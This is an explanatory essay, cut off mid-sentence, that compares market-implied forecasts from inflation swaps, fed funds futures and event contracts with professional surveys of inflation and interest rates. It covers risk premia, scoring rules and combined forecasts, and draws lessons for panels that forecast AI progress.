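# Markets, expert surveys and forecaster panels: what macroeconomic forecasting teaches about predicting AI progress

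## What market prices, surveys and forecaster panels measure

Economists have long measured what people expect of the economy either by inferring a forecast from the price of a traded asset, such as a bond or futures contract, or by averaging the answers of professional forecasters. More recently, researchers have added forecaster panels, which are fixed groups of experts or people with proven forecasting records who answer dated, checkable questions, often every month. Policymakers and investors now consult all three about artificial intelligence (AI). Few of those AI forecasts have come due, but economists have spent decades comparing how accurately market prices and surveys predict inflation and interest rates.

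Market prices and surveys, the two older sources, can differ widely. On 8 November 2022, when US consumer prices had risen by about 8% over the previous year, the price of a one-year inflation swap implied a rise of 2.9% over the next. The Blue Chip survey of business economists forecast 3.7%. *The Swaps Strike Back* (Diercks, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair of numbers to introduce a comparison that runs from 2004 to 2022. Both forecasts implied that inflation would fall by more than half within a year, but they differed in how close it would get to the 2% target of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

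The track records help show which number a reader should have believed. But a swap rate and a survey average do not measure quite the same thing, so they could differ even if all traders and economists held identical beliefs.

### Who makes the forecasts, and what they gain

A market-implied forecast is the expectation that would justify a market price. In an inflation swap, one party agrees to pay a fixed rate and the other to pay the actual inflation rate, and at the end they exchange only the difference. If the fixed rate is 2.9%, the party paying it gains when inflation exceeds 2.9%. Traders who expect higher inflation want to pay the fixed rate, traders who expect lower inflation want to receive it, and the rate moves until the two sides balance.

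The people trading swaps mostly work for large institutions, and many of them are hedging, which means protecting themselves against a loss elsewhere. A pension fund whose payments rise with prices has a reason to buy inflation protection whatever its managers think of the odds. Event contracts, which pay one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise, attract different traders. On Kalshi, the largest federally regulated prediction market in the United States, private individuals trade through brokerage apps, and professional firms such as Susquehanna stand ready to take the other side (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026, *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*). Traders in either market make money by being right. *Prediction Markets for Economic Forecasting* (Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2012) argues that this rewards people for acting on what they really believe and for finding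 out things nobody else knows.

A consensus forecast is the mean or median answer in a survey of professional forecasters. The 40 to 50 economists who answer the Blue Chip survey gain reputation. Arizona State University gives a yearly award for the most accurate Blue Chip record over four years. The latest winner, Jan Hatzius, was among the very few to anticipate the surge in growth in 2021 (ASU News, *Goldman Sachs chief economist earns ASU's top forecasting award for third time*, 2025). A prize for first place encourages forecasters to depart from the consensus. Professional caution has the opposite effect, and Diercks and colleagues note that forecasters give up some accuracy to look stable and credible. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, which runs the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, keeps its roughly 40 respondents anonymous. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) suggest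 in *Surveys of Professionals* that anonymity may discourage strategic answers, though it also removes the public credit for good ones.

The main forecaster panel for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, to members of the public, and to superforecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for exceptional records in scored forecasting; most of them finished in the top 2% in some year of a geopolitical tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Panel organisers can pay for accuracy. According to *About the Forecasting Panel*, the Social Science Prediction Platform pays panelists $200 for each half-year and a further $300 if they are in the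 top accuracy tier. Such bonuses work when the answers arrive within months, but many AI questions are about 2030 or 2040, and a bonus that far off gives forecasters little reason to think harder today.

A fixed panel has the advantage of questioning the same people each time. A survey average can move because respondents changed their minds or because different respondents replied, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats repeated questioning of one group as a way to tell real changes of view from noise. The Philadelphia survey is partly a panel, since it also tracks individuals by number, but its membership changes.

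The sources differ, too, in how often a new forecast appears and how much it reveals.

| Source | New forecast | What is reported |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation swaps, interest rate futures | Whenever traders trade | A single rate |
| Kalshi contracts on data releases and Federal Reserve decisions | Whenever traders trade | A full distribution |
| Bloomberg consensus | Once before each data release | A single number |
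| Blue Chip Economic Indicators | Monthly | A single number |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | Quarterly | Single numbers and distributions |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Monthly, on changing topics | A probability, or 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles |

A single number doesn't show how unsure forecasters are, and the spread of answers between respondents is a poor substitute. Most of the evidence that Clements and colleagues review shows only a weak link between how much forecasters disagree and how uncertain each of them is. Event contracts avoid this problem when an exchange lists several thresholds for one figure. In July 2025, a Kalshi contract on the Federal Reserve's December interest rate ending above 4% traded at 40 cents, and one on it ending above 4.25% traded at 22 cents. The 18-cent difference is the price of a bet that the rate would end above 4% but no higher than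 4.25%, which Diercks and colleagues read as an 18% probability.

Repeating the subtraction for every neighbouring pair gives the whole distribution. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, then multiplies each slice's probability by its midpoint and adds the results to get a mean. The top and bottom slices have no outer edge, so Angelini has to assume their midpoints, and the mean depends on that assumption when traders put much weight on extreme outcomes.

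### Why a price is not a plain average belief

All of this reads a price as a probability, which is only approximately right. Suppose a contract pays $x_s$ dollars if the world turns out to be in state $s$, and that state has probability $p_s$. Its price is

$$\text{price} = \frac{1}{1+r}\sum_s p_s \, m_s \, x_s$$

where $r$ is the interest rate over the life of the contract and $m_s$ is the value of a dollar in state $s$ compared with an average dollar. If a dollar were equally useful in every state, each $m_s$ would equal 1 and the price would simply be the average payoff, discounted for the wait.

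A dollar is more useful in some economic conditions than in others. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a recession begins next month, and everyone agrees that the chance is 10%. People lose jobs and savings in a recession, so a dollar might be worth 1.3 times as much to them then as an average dollar. Ignoring a month's interest, the contract would trade at 0.10 × 1.3 = 13 cents, and the opposite contract, which pays if no recession begins, would trade at 87 cents. Buyers are not making a mistake when they pay 13 cents for something that returns 10 cents on average, much as homeowners reasonably pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

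The extra 3 cents is the risk premium. Economists call the 10% the actual or physical probability and the 13% the risk-neutral probability, because it would be the right one if traders did not care about risk. The price alone reveals only the risk-neutral probability. *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* (2026) assigns physical probabilities to forecasting and risk-neutral ones to pricing derivatives.

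The same thing happens to a swap rate. If inflation has a 90% chance of being 2% and a 10% chance of being 7%, its expected value is 2.5%. If a dollar is worth 1.3 times the average in the high-inflation state, the swap rate becomes 0.87 × 2 + 0.13 × 7 = 2.65%. A premium of this kind should have pushed the swap above the survey in November 2022, but the swap was 0.8 points below it. The premium can be negative, because a trader who fears a slump with falling prices values a dollar most when inflation is low. It is usually small over short periods, though. Diercks and colleagues cite an estimate by D'Amico, Kim and Wei that puts its average absolute size at 0.12 percentage points for one-year inflation and 0.31 for five-year inflation. These are averages over four decades, and the premium in a single month could be far from them, but they make it hard to attribute most of the gap to risk.

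When traders disagree, the market price tends to be near their average belief, weighted by how much money each trader has. If a trader with $900 thinks an event has a 20% chance and a trader with $100 thinks it has a 70% chance, the plain average is 45% and the weighted average is 25%.

Delay also distorts prices. At 5% interest, a dollar that is certain to arrive in a year is worth about 95 cents today. If a platform pays no interest on stakes, and a "yes" and a "no" contract together cost a dollar, a near-certain "no" that settles in a year may therefore trade at 95 cents and the "yes" at 5 cents, which looks like a 5% chance of something nobody expects. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates this discount from contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. Among near-certain contracts, the distortion depends on the time left to settlement, and correcting for the discount reduces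 that dependence by roughly 48 to 88%. The effect is slight for contracts that settle within weeks. Snowberg and colleagues also judge the gap between risk-neutral and actual probabilities to be small in most prediction markets, but they were mainly considering contracts on elections and data releases, few of which run for years.

### Mean, median and mode

Even without the effects of risk and delay, a price and a survey answer can summarise the same beliefs differently. Suppose a forecaster gives inflation next year a 40% chance of being 2%, a 35% chance of being 3% and a 25% chance of being 6%. The mode, the most likely value, is 2%. The median, the value at which the running total of probability passes 50%, is 3%. The mean, which weights each value by its probability, is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.35%.

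An inflation swap pays in proportion to inflation, so its rate follows the mean, and the one-in-four chance of 6% raises that rate. Snowberg and colleagues classify other contracts by what they reveal. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens reveals the event's probability, and an even-money bet on whether a figure will land above a line reveals the median if the line moves until the bets on each side are equal.

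Surveys usually don't tell respondents whether to report the mean, median or mode of their forecast. Diercks and colleagues hold that answers lean towards the mode. This is plausible, because people asked for one number tend to give the one they think most likely, but direct evidence is limited. When the European Central Bank asked its own forecasters in 2008, 2013 and 2018, most at first said they reported their mean, though the median and mode later became more common. Clements and colleagues know of no comparable answers for the American survey. The organisers of the AI panel avoid the problem by asking for the 50th percentile, which is the median.

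For November 2022, the difference between mean and mode again seems at first to imply a gap in the wrong direction. If forecasters thought a surprise would most likely be on the high side, the mean was above the mode, and the swap should have been above the survey. It was below, so this difference explains the gap only if traders saw a serious chance of inflation collapsing.

### Scoring a forecast

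The simplest measure of error for numerical forecasts is the mean absolute error, the average size of the misses. Misses of 1, 1 and 4 points give (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. The root mean squared error squares the misses, averages them and takes the square root, so large misses count for more. The same three misses give √((1 + 1 + 16) / 3) ≈ 2.4. Some studies skip the square root and report the mean squared error, which ranks the sources in the same order.

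Probabilities need a different score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.)

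A good Brier score requires both calibration and higher probabilities for events that occur than for those that do not, according to the instructions that *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) gave its models. Calibration means that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. A forecaster who answers 30% to every question in a set where 30% of the events happen is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't. For full distributions, economists often use the ranked probability score, which amounts to averaging the Brier score across thresholds.

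Different accuracy measures can rank the same sources differently. Suppose that over ten years inflation is 2% seven times and 6% three times. One source always forecasts the mode, 2%, and another the mean, 3.2%. The first is closer in seven of the ten years and has a lower mean absolute error, 1.2 percentage points against 1.7. But it misses by 4 points in the other three years, which gives it a higher root mean squared error, 2.2 points against 1.8.

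Diercks and colleagues point out that if survey answers are modes, the survey should be closer to the outcome more often than the swap rate but have a larger squared error. In their data, the swap rate was instead closer in 56% of months and had the larger squared error, because of a few very large misses.

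## One-year inflation: swaps against surveys

Until about 2023, economists who compared one-year inflation forecasts mostly concluded that surveys beat markets. But the earliest of these comparisons estimated the market's forecast by applying models to the yields on ordinary government bonds, because inflation swaps were too new to have a track record. When such a model forecasts badly, the error may come from the model rather than from traders' expectations.

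### Forecasts built from bond yields

If investors want a return of 2% after inflation and expect prices to rise by 3% a year, they will demand a yield of about 5%. They would also demand 5% if they wanted 3% after inflation and expected prices to rise by 2%, or if part of the yield paid them for bearing risk. The yield alone doesn't show how much of it comes from expected inflation, the return after inflation, or payment for risk.

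In *Do macro variables, asset markets, or surveys forecast inflation better?*, Ang, Bekaert and Wei (2007) tested fifteen models that used yields to forecast US inflation. Some were simple regressions on short-term interest rates, and others assumed that nobody can make a riskless profit by trading one bond against another. For each quarter from late 1985 to 2002, they fitted every model to earlier data, forecast inflation over the following year and compared the forecast with the outcome. Their benchmark was a statistical model that predicts inflation from past inflation.

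Across four price indexes and two sample periods, the bond-yield models beat this benchmark in only 8 of 120 comparisons. For the main consumer price index (CPI), the best of these models had a root mean squared error of 1.24 percentage points, against 0.88 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Michigan survey of ordinary households also did better than the models, at 1.02. Averaging forecasts from different methods didn't generally improve on survey forecasts alone.

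Ang and colleagues suggest that the surveys did well partly because many of the best analysts presumably use statistical and economic models themselves, so a survey median already includes the models' information. The surveys did worse on an index of consumer spending prices that respondents were never asked to forecast. Inflation was also fairly stable during the test. The standard deviation of annual inflation was 1.1 points from 1986 to 2002, against 2.9 points from 1952 to 2002, so the test shows little about how accurate either kind of forecast would be during a shock.

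Faust and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting Inflation*, ran a larger comparison and again found that surveys beat models, "often by a wide margin". A very simple rule did about as well as the survey. It starts from the survey's estimate of current-quarter inflation and moves gradually to the survey's long-run forecast. Much of the forecasters' advantage therefore seems to come from knowing where inflation is now and where it will probably settle, and less from predicting the path in between. Like Ang and colleagues, Faust and Wright did not include swap rates.

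### The first tests of swap prices

A swap rate doesn't need to be split the way a yield does, because it is already a price for inflation. *Can We Rely on Market-Based Inflation Forecasts?* (Bauer and McCarthy, 2015) compared swap rates, without trying to remove a risk premium, with two surveys and two very simple forecasts. One simple forecast was that inflation would stay where it was. The other was always 2.3%, the Federal Reserve's 2% target adjusted for the difference between the index it targets and the CPI.

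The first version of their study, which called market-based expectations "poor predictors" of inflation, contained a timing error that matters for every comparison of this kind. Because official price data appear with a delay, an inflation swap settles on price levels from three months earlier. A one-year swap agreed on 31 January 2013 covers inflation from November 2012 to November 2013, but the study scored it against inflation from January 2013 to January 2014.

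Bauer (2015), in *Addendum*, scored the swaps against the correct months, which reduced their root mean squared error from 1.99 percentage points to 1.83. That closed about two-fifths of the gap with the Blue Chip survey, which had an error of 1.60. The error was 1.63 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters and 1.66 for the constant 2.3% forecast. At two years ahead, the swaps and the Survey of Professional Forecasters both had an error of 1.63, and the constant forecast had a lower one.

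The revised letter concluded that market prices could not improve on common forecasting methods. Bauer warned that the comparison did not strongly support any method, because it rested on only 33 quarterly forecasts and most of the one-year periods they covered overlapped.

Swap rates missed mainly because they followed recent inflation too closely. Bauer and McCarthy quote Faust and Wright, who observed that short-term swap rates seem "to move almost in lockstep with past inflation". When a jump in energy prices raises inflation for a few months and then fades, a constant forecast will be more accurate than one that follows the jump. One-year swap rates fell by more than 2.5 percentage points between June 2014 and January 2015, as oil prices collapsed.

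Bauer and McCarthy also checked whether the financial crisis explained their result. They compared 2005 to 2008 with 2009 to 2013, found that swaps forecast less accurately than the survey in both periods, and concluded that no single episode was responsible. But the worst months for swaps ran from October 2008 to May 2009, so the split left some of them in each period, which weakens the check.

Meyler and Grothe's *Inflation forecasts* (2015; journal version 2018) studied swaps and the surveys of professional forecasters in the euro area and the United States, and found that both predicted inflation better than statistical benchmarks. Diercks and colleagues count the study among those that favoured surveys, but add that it did not compare the two directly, because the swap and survey forecasts covered different months.

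### Eighteen years of swaps and surveys

The comparison by Diercks and colleagues uses 218 monthly forecasts made from September 2004 to October 2022, a period that includes the inflation surge after the pandemic. Because they used the monthly Blue Chip survey, they had five to seven times as many observations as the studies that relied on the quarterly survey.

They took care to make the two forecasts cover the same months. On 8 January 2023, for example, a one-year swap covered the change in prices from October 2022 to October 2023, but the November price level was already public. Counting that first month would flatter the swap, since part of the "forecast" would be a known fact. They therefore removed it and converted the remaining eleven months to an annual rate:

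$$\text{adjusted rate} = \left(\frac{1+\text{swap rate}}{1+\text{inflation in the known month}}\right)^{12/11} - 1$$

If the swap rate is 3% and prices rose by 0.5% in the known month, the adjusted annual rate for the other eleven months is (1.03 / 1.005)^(12/11) − 1, or about 2.7%. The survey forecast for the same eleven months was calculated by building up the price level from respondents' quarterly forecasts. Both forecasts were scored against the seasonally adjusted index. Swaps pay out on the unadjusted index, so this probably favoured the survey slightly.

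Over the whole sample, the survey's errors were slightly smaller than the swap's. Its mean squared error was 3.93 against 4.03 for the swap, and its mean absolute error was 1.35 points against 1.38, even though the swap was more accurate in 56% of months. Diercks and colleagues then left out the twelve months in which the adjusted swap rate was negative, meaning that traders were pricing in deflation. Eight of these months were in the financial crisis, three were at the start of the pandemic, and the other was January 2015, when Switzerland abandoned its currency's peg to the euro. Without them, the swap's mean squared error fell to 3.68 and the survey's rose slightly to 3.99.

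The table puts the main American results on one scale, the root mean squared error in percentage points.

| Comparison | Forecasts made | Market | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ang and colleagues: best bond-yield model, Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1985–2002 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Bauer: swap, Blue Chip | 2005–2013 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Diercks and colleagues: swap, Blue Chip | 2004–2022 | 2.01 | 1.98 |
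| The same, without the twelve months of negative swap rates | 2004–2022 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

The twelve months account for a disproportionate share of the total error. The averages imply that the swap typically missed by about 3.2 percentage points in those months and the survey by about 1.7.

The swap was more accurate on average over the other 206 months, but a standard test found no significant difference between the two sources, with or without the crisis months. A finer test checks whether one source is reliably worse under particular economic conditions, such as low inflation or high unemployment. In the full sample, each source was reliably worse under some conditions. Without the twelve crisis months, the swap's weaknesses largely disappeared and the survey's remained. However, consecutive monthly forecasts share ten of their eleven months, so the 218 forecasts cover only about eighteen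 separate years, and one unusual episode can decide which source looks more accurate.

The two sources also erred differently. The survey average hardly moved from 2% for most of the period. Its variance was 0.26, compared with 1.36 for the swap and 4.28 for inflation. Diercks and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this sluggishness to forecasters anchoring on old numbers and revising in small steps. Swap rates moved more, which made them less accurate in 2008 and more accurate when inflation rose sharply in 2021. Both were too low on average, at 1.76% for the swap and 2.14% for the survey, while inflation averaged 2.54%. Both missed the surge, though the swap came somewhat closer.

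### How a swap rate can fall when beliefs do not

The investment bank Lehman Brothers had pledged large quantities of TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, as collateral for its borrowing. When it failed in September 2008, the collateral went on sale all at once, at whatever price it would fetch.

If an ordinary government bond yields 2.5% and a TIPS yields 0.5%, the difference of 2 points is called the breakeven rate. It is roughly the inflation rate at which the two bonds would pay the same. If forced selling then meets few buyers and drives down the price of the TIPS until it yields 3%, the breakeven rate becomes −0.5%. Investors then appear to expect falling prices, even though their expectations haven't changed.

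The fall reached swaps because traders can get protection against inflation in either market. Traders who can buy it cheaply through TIPS and sell it at a higher rate through swaps will do so, which pushes the swap rate down. Normally the buying also pushes the price of TIPS back up, and the inflation rates implied by the two markets converge. But TIPS buyers must pay the full price of the bond up front, and in late 2008 few had the cash or credit to do it. A swap requires no such payment, but it is another firm's promise to pay in a year's time, and Lehman's failure had just made such promises less attractive. The swap market was also small. In 2017, daily trading was about $1 billion in inflation swaps and $20 billion in TIPS.

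Swap rates fell less than breakeven rates. Diercks and colleagues find that swap rates were furthest above TIPS breakeven rates in 2008 and early 2020, which fits the explanation that the trouble began in the bond market and spread.

Some of the fall in swap rates probably reflected traders' beliefs. By July 2009 US consumer prices were about 2% lower than a year earlier, so it was reasonable to fear deflation in the autumn of 2008. A negative risk premium may have contributed too. But swap rates still implied deflation until May 2009, and prices rose by about 2% over the twelve months covered by the May contract.

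### The risk premium grows with the horizon

Risk premiums do not seem to have been the main problem with one-year swap rates, since they did not spoil the forecasts in ordinary months. D'Amico, Kim and Wei estimate a one-year premium that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative and averages −0.01 percentage points, while their five-year premium averages 0.22 points. In another study that Diercks and colleagues cite, Kliem and Meyer-Gohde estimate premiums of about 0.1 points at short horizons and 0.6 at ten years.

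Premiums grow with the horizon because inflation shocks tend to last. If inflation rises unexpectedly and stays high, someone holding a one-year contract loses money for a few months, while someone holding a ten-year contract loses money for years. Investors therefore require a larger premium to hold the longer contract.

Estimates of the premium also disagree more at long horizons. For ten-year inflation, Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch found an average premium of about −0.05 points from 2003 to 2008, Grishchenko and Huang found about 0.15 points, and Chernov and Mueller, with a longer sample, found nearly 2 points. If a ten-year market rate stands at 2.5%, these estimates imply that investors could be expecting anything from about 0.5% to a little over 2.5%. The premium is small at one year, but at ten years it can be larger than the differences in expected inflation that a forecaster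 wants to measure.

### Combining the two

Because the two sources fail at different times, averaging them could reduce the error. Diercks and colleagues found that the fixed weights that would have given the lowest mean absolute error from 2004 to 2022 were roughly half on the swap and half on the survey. An exact half-and-half average had a mean squared error of 3.79, compared with 4.03 for the swap and 3.93 for the survey.

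That is a small gain, and the arithmetic of averaging shows why. If the swap misses by $e_1$ and the survey by $e_2$, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2e_1e_2}{4}$$

Averaged over all months, the squared error is 3.79 for the combination and 4.03 and 3.93 for the two forecasts, so the average of $e_1e_2$ must be about 3.6. If the misses had been unrelated, that average would have been near zero and the combination's mean squared error about 2, compared with about 4 if they had been identical. The swap and the survey therefore nearly always missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. Averaging them reduced the root mean squared error from 1.98 points, for the better of the two, to 1.95.

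The best weights also depend on the years used to find them. When Diercks and colleagues used a rolling window of the latest ten years of forecasts, the weight on the swap rose to about 70% by 2022. The rise came partly from the financial crisis dropping out of the window. The inflation surge then entered it, and swap rates had been a little higher than the survey during the surge. When errors were squared and deflation months were left out, the best weight on the swap reached 100% by the end. Someone who had followed the ten-year record in 2015, when the crisis still dominated it, would have put little weight on swaps.

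A better approach is to change the weights when there are signs that the swap market is in trouble. Diercks and colleagues built a rule that does this using only last month's swap rate, $z$. The rule has two sets of weights and slides between them according to

$$G = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(z-c)}}$$

Here $G$ is the share given to the first set of weights, which favours the swap, and $1-G$ is the share given to the second, which favours the survey. The two sets count equally when the swap rate is $c$, and $\gamma$ sets how abruptly the weighting shifts between them. The estimate of $c$ is 1.0%. Above that, the swap gets more than half of the weight, and during the recent surge it got about 80%. When the swap rate is below about −1.25%, the swap gets less than 10%.

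This rule had a mean squared error of 3.52 over the whole sample, but that figure is too favorable because the same data were used to set the weights and test them. Diercks and colleagues repeated the exercise from 2006 onward, using only what was known at each date. The rule's error was then 3.87, against 4.12 for the half-and-half average, 4.24 for the survey and 4.42 for the swap. This test still benefits from some hindsight, since they chose the swap rate as the warning signal after trying several others and knowing what had happened in 2008 and 2020. The rule did about as well when they instead used the VIX, an index of how much volatility stock traders expect, but worse when they used the volatility of inflation breakevens.

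The warning signal makes sense regardless of the sample. Central banks work hard to prevent deflation, so a one-year rate far below zero is more likely to come from a broken market than from a careful forecast.

### Swaps and surveys in Europe

European results, like American ones, have moved from a tie between swaps and surveys towards a modest lead for swaps. Baumann, Darracq Pariès and colleagues found in *Inflation Expectations and Their Role in Eurosystem Forecasting* (2021) that market and survey measures in the euro area "do not systematically outperform each other". Their data included little of the inflation surge.

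*Evaluating Forecast Performance of Market-based Measures of Inflation Expectations in Europe* (Acharya, Harikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) compares one-year inflation swaps with surveys in the euro area and the United Kingdom from 2014 to 2023. The swaps were slightly more accurate than the surveys in the euro area. They were also more accurate in the United Kingdom, where the comparison included the Bank of England's forecasts. All the forecasts were similar before the pandemic, and all of them missed the later surge in inflation by a wide margin. The swaps did better because they rose faster once inflation had started to climb. Even the most accurate euro area forecast had a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points.

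At longer horizons, five years for the euro area and two for Britain, swaps and surveys were about equally accurate. The euro area result is little evidence about which is better, because five-year forecasts that could be scored by the end of 2023 were made by the end of 2018, before the pandemic, and all missed the inflation surge in the same way. Subtracting an estimated risk premium from the swap rates barely improved their accuracy at any horizon. Acharya and colleagues did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

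The most recent test, Kothe (2026), in *Regime-dependent predictive accuracy and structural stability of Eurozone inflation swaps*, looks at swaps alone. Kothe used a statistical model to sort the months since 2008 into calm and volatile periods for euro area inflation, and then estimated

$$\text{inflation} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{swap rate} + \text{error}$$

separately for each kind of period. If swap rates are unbiased forecasts, $\alpha$ should be 0 and $\beta$ should be 1. For one-year swaps, Kothe could not reject this in either kind of period. Their typical error nevertheless rose from 0.79 points in calm periods to 3.00 in volatile ones. A one-year swap rate was thus centred in roughly the right place throughout, but in volatile periods it was nearly four times less precise.

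Three-year swaps failed the test in both calm and volatile periods. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 2.5 points in calm periods and 3.8 in volatile ones, and $\beta$ was far from 1, so later inflation did not move one-for-one with the swap rate. Kothe ties the failure in volatile periods to a risk premium that grows when investors are nervous. That is plausible, but three-year forecasts made around 2020 all missed the same unexpected surge in inflation. With so few separate episodes, it is hard to tell whether a large premium or one very bad surprise caused the failure.

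### What followed November 2022

The error figures in Diercks and colleagues leave out the November 2022 forecasts, 2.9% from the swap and 3.7% from the survey, because the sample ended a month earlier. By their timing rule, a swap agreed that November covered the change in prices from August 2022 to August 2023. US consumer prices rose by 3.7% over those twelve months, according to official figures. Excluding September 2022, for which the figure was already public, prices rose at an annual rate of about 3.6% over the remaining eleven months. The survey was almost exactly right, and the swap was 0.7 or 0.8 points too low.

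The opposite result could easily come from comparing the forecasts with inflation from November 2022 to November 2023, although neither forecast was for those months. Prices rose by 3.1% over that year, which is closer to the swaps' 2.9% than to the survey's 3.7%. But inflation was slowing, as the survey respondents expected. In January 2023 they forecast an annual rate of 3.25% for the first quarter and about 2.4% for the last, so their forecast for a window starting three months later would have been lower than 3.7%.

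There was some warning in the past record that the swap might be less accurate than the survey in November 2022, when it was 0.8 points lower. Diercks and colleagues found that the swap came closer 68% of the time when it was above the survey or no more than 0.3 points below it. Given the overall figure of 56%, this implies that it came closer only about 44% of the time when it was further below. Those months include the crisis, which accounts for some of the difference.

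With the swap rate well above 1%, the switching rule would instead have put about 80% of the weight on the swap and forecast roughly 3.1%, about half a point too low. A plain average of the two numbers, 3.3%, would have been about 0.3 points too low.

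## Interest rates: futures against surveys, and the errors they share

Swaps and surveys have forecast US inflation about equally well, but market prices have predicted the Federal Reserve's policy rate more accurately than surveys at horizons of up to a year. Both have tended to overpredict the rate, especially when the Federal Reserve was cutting it. Economists disagree about whether the error in market prices reflects a risk premium or mistaken expectations.

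### How a futures price becomes a forecast

The Federal Reserve steers the federal funds rate, which banks charge each other for overnight loans. Futures on this rate have traded in Chicago since October 1988. As Piazzesi and Swanson (2008) explain in *Futures prices as risk-adjusted forecasts of monetary policy*, each contract covers one calendar month and settles on the average of the daily rates in that month. If someone buys the December contract at 4% in June and the December rate averages 3.75%, the buyer receives one month's interest at 0.25% on the contract size of $5 million, or about $1,042. If the rate averages 4.25%, the buyer pays the same amount. Neither side pays anything to enter the contract, so without a risk premium the agreed rate would be the traders' average forecast.

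Working out the chance of a particular decision takes one more step, because the contract settles on a monthly average. Suppose the rate is 4%, the Federal Reserve will announce its decision halfway through the month, and the only options are no change and a quarter-point cut. A cut would apply to only half of the month, so it would lower the average by 0.125 points, to 3.875%. A futures rate of 3.95% is 0.05 points below the current rate, which is 40% of that drop, so it implies a 40% chance of a cut. Kalshi's contracts pay out on the decision itself, so they don't need this conversion.

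Futures trade heavily only up to about six months ahead. For longer horizons, economists use overnight index swaps, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the overnight rate accumulated over the contract's life. If the fixed rate is 4% on a six-month swap and 3.8% on a one-year swap, the implied rate for the second half of the year is about 3.6%.

### How much better market rates have been

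Diercks and Carl (2019), in *A Simple Macro-Finance Measure of Risk Premia in Fed Funds Futures*, compared futures with the median Blue Chip forecast from 1991 to 2018. They paired each survey, which respondents complete in the last week of a month, with futures rates from the end of that month. The root mean squared error was 0.29 percentage points for futures and 0.31 for the survey at three months ahead, 0.58 and 0.62 at six months, and 0.83 and 0.94 at nine months.

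In *Conflicting Signals*, Diercks and Munir (2020) found a wider gap using swap rates over the fifteen years to 2020. They also asked which source to believe when the two disagree. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Horizon and days included | Market rate | Blue Chip | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months, all days | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Six months, market more than 0.25 below survey | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
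| One year, all days | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| One year, market more than 0.50 below survey | 0.77 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

In June 2019, for example, Blue Chip respondents expected no change in the rate for nine months, while swap rates implied cuts of 0.75 percentage points. The Federal Reserve cut by that much between July and October. Averaging the two sources helped a little with inflation, but for interest rates it made the forecast worse than the market rate alone.

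Some of the futures' advantage comes from timing. Diercks and Munir scored the forecasts every day, but the survey appears once a month, so on most days traders had seen news that the respondents had not. When Diercks and Carl matched the dates, the survey's six-month error was only 6% larger than the futures error, down from 24% in the daily comparison. The two studies use different years and error measures, so timing may not account for the whole difference.

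The results for days of disagreement need care, because Diercks and Munir studied only days when the market rate was below the survey. Those days cluster around the cuts of 2007–08, 2019 and 2020. Whenever both forecasts were too high, the market's was closer simply because it was lower. At the one-year horizon there were just ten separate episodes of wide disagreement, and the survey had the largest error in eight of them. Traders seem to have noticed coming cuts earlier than economists did. There is much less evidence about which to believe when the market rate is far above the survey.

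### Premium or surprise

Futures rates were too high on average, even though they beat the survey. Piazzesi and Swanson found that between 1988 and 2005, the rate for one month ahead averaged 0.03 percentage points above the eventual outcome, and the rate for six months ahead averaged 0.31 points above. The misses were three to five times larger in recessions. They were also partly predictable, since employment growth and the futures rate itself accounted for 39% of the variation in the six-month misses. Subtracting the predicted miss from the futures rate, using only data available at the time, cut the typical six-month error from 0.66 points to 0.50.

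Piazzesi and Swanson call these predictable misses risk premia. Banks use futures to hedge their loans, and the traders on the other side have nothing to hedge. Those traders bought heavily in late 2000, shortly before the Federal Reserve began to cut rates, and sold in late 1993, before it began to raise them. Piazzesi and Swanson infer that the hedgers were in effect paying these traders for insurance. Competition might not remove such a payment, because traders face limits on the size of their bets and may be most afraid of losses in recessions, when their own jobs are at risk. Piazzesi and Swanson add that "risk premia" is only their label, and that mistaken beliefs could produce the same pattern.

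One difficulty for the premium explanation is that the misses are in the wrong direction. Futures buyers gain when the Federal Reserve cuts rates, which it usually does in a slump, when an extra dollar is worth most. They should therefore accept a small average loss, which would put the futures rate below the expected rate, but it was above the actual one. Diercks and Carl estimate that the premium was slightly positive in the early 1990s, at about 0.01 percentage points for each month ahead, and turned negative around 2000.

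Other economists think that investors were surprised. Cieslak (2018), in *Short-rate expectations and unexpected returns in treasury bonds*, found that investors overestimated future short-term rates most in downturns and when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates. At a one-year horizon, errors about the real interest rate (the rate minus expected inflation) made up 80% of the variation in forecast errors. Cieslak attributes more than half of that to the Federal Reserve cutting more aggressively than the public expected.

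Schmeling, Schrimpf and Steffensen (2022) separated the two explanations in *Monetary Policy Expectation Errors* by using a survey as a stand-in for what traders believed:

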